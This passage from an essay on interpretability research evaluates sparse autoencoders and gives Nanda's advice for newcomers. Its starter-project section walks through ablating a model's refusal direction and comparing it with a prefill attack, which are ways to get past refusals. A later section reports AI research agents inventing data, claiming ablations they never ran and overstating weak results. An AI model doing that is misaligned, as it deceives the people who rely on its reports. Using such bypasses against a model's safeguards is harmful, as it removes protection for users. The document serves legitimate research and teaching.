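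This objective doesn't measure whether features are meaningful, and the penalty can work against meaningful features. Suppose a model represents "dog" and "golden retriever" as perpendicular directions of length one, and adds them together when it processes text about a golden retriever. An SAE that uses both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature in the combined direction, also of length one, reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "golden retriever" feature that includes "dog", and a "dog" feature that stays inactive for golden retrievers. Researchers call this feature absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on 95% of words starting with S and inexplicably misses the rest.

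The usual score for reconstruction is

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀).

H is the model's ordinary prediction loss, H* is the loss when researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss when they replace it with zeros. More active features make reconstruction easier, so researchers compare SAEs at the same sparsity, meaning the same average number of active features per token.

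A perfect score would mean that the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, but a partial score is hard to interpret. With invented losses of H = 2.5, H* = 2.8 and H₀ = 12.5, the SAE recovers 97%, but the loss still rises by 0.3, which means that the model typically gives the right next token about 26% less probability. If replacing the activations with zeros had raised the loss only to 5.5, the same reconstruction would have scored 90%. The score doesn't show which predictions got worse. Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee an explanation, because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary could give every activation its own feature.

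Researchers also score interpretability by how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from its label. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind warn in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that averaging over features can mislead. An SAE could have 9,900 perfectly labelled features for rare word pairs, and 100 uninterpretable features that are always active and are responsible for everything useful the SAE does. Its average score would be 0.99. If a typical token activates those 100 features and one of the others, weighting features by how often they are active reduces the average to about 0.01.

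### Scores on random networks

If these scores measure what a model has learned, they should be much worse for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. In many settings, labels for the resulting features predicted the features' activity about as well as labels for the trained models' features did. The test could detect failure, since scores fell nearly to chance when the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a word.

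The likely reason is that a random network still carries information about the current word. An SAE can find a feature for "the" in it, and a language model can label that feature correctly. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the standard scores didn't reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random networks still responded to only one or a few. So SAEs on trained models probably find learned structure, but a high average label score isn't evidence of it.

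In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept its feature directions close to random starting points. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.72.

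The comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. It could therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was initially perpendicular to it. Two random directions in that model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this SAE could still learn a great deal. The result still casts doubt on the scores, because they hardly changed when the researchers imposed this limit.

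### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing as an outside task because a good dictionary ought to help with it. If features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need fewer examples and be less affected by irrelevant details. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B. For each SAE probe, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

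Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone who chooses a method for each dataset using validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved that person's test results. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result would have favoured SAEs unfairly. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also brought no meaningful average improvement when there were as few as two training examples or one class was very rare. Validation data would have been misleading when training data was mislabelled or test inputs were altered, so for those cases they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

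A feature can detect less than its label suggests. One labelled "mentions of living rooms" separated English sentences that mentioned living rooms from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase for "living room" at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Those probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. The Anthropic baseline did the same with each number in the raw activations, a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly. When their own SAE probes used the whole text but the baselines used only the last token, the SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. Adding a baseline that learned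 which tokens to attend to lowered the figure to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

They then compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity, but their small advantage in probing was not statistically significant.

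### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features. In the detection test, each method had to recognise passages that contained a concept. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

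| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
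| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The two SAE rows suggest that bad labels, rather than bad features, caused most of the SAEs' deficit in detection. When Wu and colleagues chose features using the same labelled examples as the other methods, the SAEs' AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is still only about as good as counting words, and choosing features this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the SAEs, so success at one task is poor evidence of success at the other.

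Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They labelled features using the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, so a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" was labelled "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best-matching features from each forum and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting remained better.

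This is good evidence that some SAE features steer far better than 0.165 suggests. It doesn't show that SAEs have caught up with LoRA, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new, simpler labels. The procedure also starts from concepts that the SAE represents well, whereas a developer usually starts with a concept for which the SAE may have no good feature.

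The best features for steering are also not necessarily the easiest to interpret. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method of its kind, and the correlation between interpretability and usefulness for steering disappeared among the selected features.

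### Whether one score predicts another

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and ran eight evaluations on them. When fewer than 100 features were active, the Matryoshka design ranked fifth for loss recovered, but at the sparsities researchers usually use, it did best on five of the eight evaluations, including the one for absorption. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, loss recovered and label scores generally improved, but absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Someone who optimised only reconstruction would not have chosen the Matryoshka design, and might have made absorption worse by choosing a larger dictionary.

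Some of the evaluations were unsound. Chanin later recommended dropping two of the five on which Matryoshka SAEs had scored best. One was spurious correlation removal, on which the perfect SAE in Chanin's synthetic test scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The other was targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether ablating the features for one class damages only that class's probe. Scores on it fell as SAEs trained, at least when researchers ablated many features. Matryoshka SAEs' advantage in absorption doesn't depend on either evaluation, but that advantage doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the right features. In a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, with some features much rarer than others, Matryoshka SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features.

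Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three random seeds each. On many of the scores, a different version came out best with each seed. Only seven of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. This helps explain why designers kept using reconstruction, which is sensitive to small changes that most scores closer to practical use don't detect. The most reliable of the other measurements was a probing score based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, instead of the five in the original version.

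### Why Google DeepMind cut back

To help decide whether their team should keep working on SAEs, Smith and colleagues tested them on detecting users' harmful intent. They trained probes on requests that included some jailbreaks, then tested the probes on other datasets and on jailbreaks left out of the training data. They predicted that probes using a few SAE features would generalize better to the new data.

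Instead, an ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC of 0.999. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A reconstruction score can also miss the loss of information that matters mainly on unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's performance fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

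In March 2025 the team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. It did not think this result alone justified the change, but other groups had found similar problems when using SAEs to probe models, steer them and remove knowledge from them. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases where they beat baselines should be easier to find. They kept SAEs as a tool, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

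In its December 2025 strategy post, Google DeepMind called its earlier choice of measures a significant tactical error. The team had hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would provide an interpretable representation of any activation. In the six months after Anthropic's 2023 study, it became clear that SAEs still worked on frontier models, but the team learned little about whether they could provide such a representation. The team now thinks it should have measured progress with proxy tasks from the start, such as testing whether an SAE probe still works on unfamiliar data.

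Smith and colleagues are less sure what their test proved, because they came to doubt that even a perfect SAE would beat a linear probe on it. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If it isn't, a probe limited to a few features would fail even if every feature were right.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

In that experiment, SAEs had also helped the team improve the competing linear probes. While checking which SAE features best separated harmful requests from harmless ones, the team noticed one that seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, and suspected it might never have noticed this one using linear probes alone.

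Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. A sparse autoencoder feature for punctuation separated the two classes well because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. The simpler method could therefore have exposed the flaw in the dataset. But they already knew about the flaw when they ran it, so the comparison doesn't show whether a sparse autoencoder or logistic regression would help more when researchers don't yet know what is wrong.

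*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the conflicting results arise because SAEs are bad at detecting or changing a concept researchers already have in mind, but good at finding out which concepts are there. Google DeepMind agrees, and for a known concept it recommends building a dataset and using simpler methods. Its examples of discovery include the finding that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and signs that models plan ahead.

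The distinction fits the evidence, but the claim that SAEs help with discovery has had easier tests. In the probing and steering studies, researchers compared SAEs with strong baselines on tasks chosen in advance. The examples of discovery are successes that people chose to report, and SAEs did little to help AuditBench's agent find hidden behaviours. A fairer test would give several groups the same unfamiliar models and amount of time, let only some use SAEs, and count the findings that later experiments confirm.

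Better designs might also change the results for known concepts. Smith and colleagues thought Matryoshka SAEs had made substantial progress on absorption. They had also changed the sparsity penalty to penalize features more heavily if they were active on more than about 10% of tokens. This largely eliminated such features, many of which seemed uninterpretable, but it made reconstruction slightly worse, so the change scored worse on the measure most designers were using.

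### Choosing a measure before building the method

The tests that changed people's minds mostly used old techniques: logistic regression, differences between averages, and prompts. Researchers could have run small versions of these tests on the first SAEs, before training hundreds more. They would have needed to write down what SAEs should make possible if features matched a model's concepts, and then compare SAEs with the best simple alternative at doing it. Repeating the interpretability scores on a network with random weights would also have taken little effort.

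An early test can also make a method look less useful than it is. The first SAEs had faults that later designs reduced, and a group that dropped the method after one failed probing experiment might never have found the question-mark problem. A poor early result is a good reason to invest less in a method and find out why it failed, but a weaker reason to abandon it, especially when results on one task are a poor guide to results on another, as in AxBench.

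None of this shows that full reverse engineering is impossible, because SAEs are only one way of dividing activations into parts, and networks might have understandable parts that SAEs don't find. The fact that linear probes outperformed SAEs is also weak evidence about how well SAEs help researchers understand a model, since a probe can detect harmful intent without explaining how the model recognises it.

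Two findings count against basing a complete account on today's SAEs. Google DeepMind reports a significant reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing, and a complete account would have to explain what the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features, which is hard to reconcile with a single true list of features.

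Gao's work on weight-sparse transformers does not depend on SAEs, but it also relies on internal scores, in this case the size and faithfulness of circuits. Drori found that searching for smaller circuits could produce misleading ones. The bracket-counting circuit yielded predictions of its model's mistakes, so researchers could check the scores now by testing whether models with smaller circuits at the same faithfulness yield better predictions of this kind.

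## How newcomers are advised to start

The most detailed public advice for beginners is a guide that Nanda published in September 2025, after mentoring about 50 junior researchers. He calls it highly opinionated. His main advice is to learn the minimum needed to run experiments, start research, and go back to the theory when a project requires it. In December 2025 he added a note pointing readers to his Google DeepMind team's new strategy. He kept the training plan the same but changed which projects he recommends after it.

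### From tutorials to sprints

The first stage lasts at most a month. Nanda assumes readers know Python and some machine learning. He advises them to become fluent in linear algebra, write a small transformer from scratch, and learn to code activation patching and linear probes. He also wants them to know how to use an existing SAE, but they don't need to train one. One exercise is to make a steering vector from 32 happy and 32 sad prompts and add it to a model while it generates text. Another language model then rates whether the text got happier. Nanda warns against spending months reading papers before writing any code.

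In the second stage, which takes two to four weeks, beginners do throwaway projects of one to five days each. After each project they spend at least an hour working out what went wrong. They then move gradually to the third stage, in which they work in sprints of one to two weeks. They review each sprint and drop the project unless it is going very well. Someone who follows this plan starts the first sprint within about two months.

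### Why choosing good questions comes last

Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides a project into four phases:

- **Finding an idea.** The researcher chooses a problem, or gets one from a mentor or a paper.
- **Exploring.** The aim is to gain information, and the researcher does not need a hypothesis yet.
- **Testing.** The researcher now has a specific hypothesis and looks for evidence for and against it.
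- **Writing up.** The researcher reduces the findings to a few claims, with enough evidence to persuade a sceptic.

Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should be testing when they are still exploring. They think they ought to have a clear next step, and feel bad when they don't. In the guide, he says exploring often takes more than half of a project. He suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and picking another problem after two or three dead ends.

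He orders the skills by how quickly a researcher finds out whether they did something well:

| Time until feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing and debugging experiments, interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck, writing up |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment, knowing when to change direction, spotting a bad idea in advance |
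| Months | Coming up with good research questions |

Someone can practise debugging hundreds of times in a month, but may learn whether a question was good only a few times a year. Nanda therefore tells beginners to "cheat" by borrowing questions from others. This is sensible, though it rests on his experience as a mentor and not on a comparison of people who learned the skills in different orders. Even with a borrowed question, some feedback is slow. A beginner learns at once whether the code runs, but Nanda counts noticing that a result doesn't support its claim among the skills that are slower to learn.

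Research taste is judgement, built through experience, about which questions and results are worth pursuing. Nanda uses the term broadly to include noticing which anomalies are interesting, designing experiments that distinguish between rival hypotheses, and choosing which findings a paper should focus on. He warns that novices often become confident in their ideas well before they can tell which ideas are bad.

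Nanda designed his exercises for learning research taste to shorten the wait for feedback. Before meeting a mentor, a researcher can write down what they expect the mentor to say, then ask about every difference. They can list 20 ideas, score each out of ten, and compare their scores with the mentor's. Someone without a mentor can read a paper's introduction, predict its methods and results, and read on to check. These exercises teach people to imitate the taste of established researchers, which helps only as far as that taste is good. Nanda says many mentors are not great researchers and may have bad taste.

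### First questions and old fads

Nanda suggests two kinds of starter project. One is to replicate a key result from a known paper and extend it, for example by testing whether probes for true and false statements still work on a newer model. The other is to investigate one odd thing, such as a model trained to hide a secret word. He advises beginners to do some of each and to avoid projects that need a lot of computing power.

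Replication is especially useful in a field with so little ground truth. A beginner who repeats a published experiment on the original model knows roughly what result to expect, so a very different one probably means there is a bug. With an original question, it is harder to tell a bug from a discovery.

Once the throwaway projects are over, Nanda wants people to avoid fads, meaning lines of work that were popular for a year or so before the field moved on. Newcomers who catch up by reading old papers may not notice that this has happened. He lists three, and he worked on at least two of them himself:

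- **Toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.** His example is his own study of modular addition, and he doubts that more work of this kind would reveal much about real models.
- **Circuits made of attention heads and layers.** These parts often have no clear meaning of their own, so researchers who had found a circuit often had no way to dig deeper.
- **Small improvements to SAEs.** Such papers made sense while SAEs might have transformed the field, but he thinks that moment has passed.

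Nanda says that finding a new circuit is no longer enough, and that the researcher has to use it to reveal something deeper about the model that was not obvious. The bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found would meet this standard, because they used it to predict mistakes. The rule is a good guide to what will interest other researchers, but following it too strictly would discourage people from checking old circuits. For example, Zhang and colleagues returned to the indirect object circuit, one of the best known, and discovered that it misses most of the model's errors.

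### A starter project, from question to result

One of Nanda's suggested projects is to replicate the finding that a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. Suppose a beginner wants to know whether this holds for a newer open model. The numbers below are invented.

The beginner collects harmful and harmless requests of similar length and grammar, and sets aside 100 harmful ones for the final test. They record the residual stream at the end of each remaining prompt and compute

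r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests).

If v is r scaled to length one, ablating the direction means replacing every activation h with

h − (v · h)v.

The beginner could take r from any of several layers, so they choose one using prompts other than the final 100 prompts. Choosing the layer that does best on those 100 would exaggerate the result.

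Before running the test, the beginner predicts in writing that the model will refuse at least 90 of the 100 requests normally and fewer than 30 after the ablation. They also run the code on an older model for which the finding is well established. If the code doesn't reproduce the finding there, the problem is probably in the code.

A prefill attack is a much simpler way to get around a refusal than ablation, so a beginner needs to compare the two before claiming that ablation is a useful method. This baseline matters less for the claim that the model uses the ablated direction.

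Ablating a random direction is too weak a control because it usually changes the activation much less than ablating the refusal direction does. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for about 1/64 of an activation's length. If the refusal direction accounts for a quarter, ablating it changes the activation 16 times as much. A fairer control subtracts (v · h)u, where v is the refusal direction, h is the activation and u is a random direction of length one, so that both changes are equally large. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses a random direction of matched size when scoring steering. A second control uses a direction computed from two harmless topics, such as cooking and travel, because a meaningful direction may disturb the model more than a random one.

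The beginner then reads all the answers:

| Version | Refusals | Coherent answers | Incoherent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| Refusal direction ablated | 12 | 61 | 27 |
| Random direction, change of equal size | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooking-versus-travel direction, change of equal size | 91 | 6 | 3 |
| Prefill attack | 48 | 51 | 1 |

Counting refusals with a program that searches for phrases like "I'm sorry" could produce a false positive. The program would report that refusals fell from 94 to 12 and treat the other 88 answers as successes, but 27 of those are incoherent, which may only mean that the ablation damaged the model. Nanda gives a real example of this mistake. Researchers who invented a method for removing knowledge from models thought it relied on a meaningful steering vector. Others later found that the vector was so large that it broke the model, and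 that a random one worked just as well.

In the invented results, coherent answers still rose from 6 to 61, and neither control had a similar effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction when it refuses, but it doesn't show how the model recognises a harmful request or whether other directions also matter. The ten-point lead over the prefill attack could easily be chance with only 100 requests. The next experiment should ablate the direction on harmless requests. If those answers are also incoherent, the ablation does general damage.

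The beginner allows five days for the project. If the code doesn't reproduce the finding on the older model after two days, they ask for help or choose another project. If it works on the older model but not the new one, they check that they used the new model's chat format, since Nanda warns that the wrong format can corrupt results unnoticed. If it still fails, they write up the failure, because Nanda values a well-analysed negative result above a weak positive one. If everything works early, they spend the remaining time on one extension, such as testing whether the direction still matters when a model reasons at length before refusing.

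### When the choice depends on who is right

Someone who favours full reverse engineering could accept nearly everything in the first two stages, because patching, probing and careful controls are useful on any view. The disagreement begins with the sprints. If Gao and ARC are right, a beginner could reasonably spend months on a weight-sparse transformer, or on one of ARC's networks with a few hundred weights. These models need little computing power, and ARC's test of an explanation doesn't depend on anyone's taste. If Nanda is right, the same beginner would learn useful skills but probably nothing that helps with frontier models.

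Employers have moved towards Nanda's view. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team, which long aimed to fully understand networks, now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is useful to someone who wants a job there, but weaker evidence about which view is correct. The team changed partly because it urgently needs to investigate misbehaving models, which it would need to do even if full reverse engineering were possible in the long run.

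The update also weakens the case for the guide's advice to start by talking to a model and reading its chain of thought. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The chain of thought still takes little effort to read, but it probably leaves out more of the model's reasoning.

In the guide, Nanda says the best arguments he has heard for a PhD are that students can spend years on a topic no company would fund and that they learn to set their own research agenda. The drawbacks he lists are four to six years away from an industry laboratory, pressure to publish, low pay and the risk of a bad supervisor. He has no PhD, and told 80,000 Hours, laughing, that the key to his success was "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD". But in the same interview he put his success down mostly to luck and to having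 joined the field when it was tiny, neither of which a newcomer can now copy. A PhD makes more sense for someone who thinks the field needs slow, basic work than for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years.

### Experiments that AI agents now run

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that language models are bad at matching experts but good at junior-level work, which makes the field easier to enter. Agents have since taken over more of that work. In 2025, Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* described an agent that steered an image generator using the difference between smiling and frowning faces. The agent also searched for the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi. When asked to find interesting SAE features in a genomics model, it rediscovered one from a published paper. Khadka's 2026 agent automates the search for circuits, though people still have to interpret each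 component.

Agents are less good at judging their results. Goodfire found that they sometimes invented data when a bug blocked them, described poor scores as "meaningful signal", and accepted 100% accuracy without questioning it. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) reported that some agents claimed to have run ablations when the code contained none. Both concluded that checking the work had become the bottleneck.

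Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, checked 30 interpretability projects, 20 by an AI agent and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, but this figure overstates the problem. A project failed a check if any of three automated runs failed it, and many of the agent's errors were coding mistakes that it soon fixed. Other failures were more serious. In one project, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit, but repeating the analysis gave 0.72, because it had used only some of the examples.

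Agents can also do part of the checking. Human reviewers found 87 problems in the 30 projects. A second agent, which could run the code, found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers had missed. When it could not run code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%. The reviewers also wrote the study, so outsiders might have judged some of the extra problems differently. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* warns about testing such agents by whether they reproduce published findings. One reason for caution, according to Bai and colleagues, is that an agent may remember the published conclusion instead of deriving it.

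By September 2026, Tan and colleagues had benchmarked ten agents on finding the best feature for a concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 SAE features. The best agent's features scored 93 out of 100 at separating the concept from similar texts, close to the 99 for features chosen by experts. For steering, the best agent score was 31, compared with 58 for the experts.

The researchers conclude that agents lag in causal validation, but the agents could only measure when features were active and could not try steering before they answered. Some of the expert features came from public steering examples, so people already knew they steered well. The test is therefore weak evidence of how agents would do if they could run steering experiments. It is better evidence that agents often design good comparisons and then misread the measurements, another weakness the researchers report. The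 ten agents did not include newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

Agents do better when a score defines success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents devised training methods to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting from human ideas did not help the agents. The agents were working on alignment training and had public benchmarks to optimise. Interpretability has so far seldom had a score that researchers can trust, so it is harder to automate in the same way.

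Agents are best at the skills Nanda wants beginners to learn first, but someone who never debugs an experiment may find it hard to notice when an agent's result is wrong. Nanda advises writing code by hand when the aim is to learn, using a language model only as a tutor, and letting agents write throwaway code. He also recommends rewriting the key experiments by hand before publishing if a model wrote most of the original code.

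### What mentoring programmes ask for

A mentor can supply the skills that are slow to learn while a newcomer learns the faster ones. Nanda advises writing to papers' first authors and to researchers who have recently joined a team, rather than to well-known researchers, who rarely have time. A short, specific question about someone's work is more likely to get an answer than a request for mentorship.

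In 2025, Nanda asked applicants to his group in the MATS programme to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice and send him a write-up. He encouraged them to use language models but said he would reject careless machine-written text. About 32 people would enter a five-week online phase, and about eight of them would go on to 12 weeks of supervised research.

MATS as a whole has a more standardised application process. Applicants to the empirical track of its Winter 2027 round took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced completed one or two assessments of research taste and technical implementation, including a coding test of three to five hours, and mentors could add interviews and work tests. For its Autumn 2026 round, MATS welcomed technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they could show strong reasoning and research potential.

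Nanda tells beginners not to worry about research taste at first, but applicants to MATS may have to show some before they get a mentor. A few small, finished projects are probably the best preparation. They give an applicant practice in choosing between experiments, and a public write-up lets a mentor see how the applicant handled a result that looked too good to be true.
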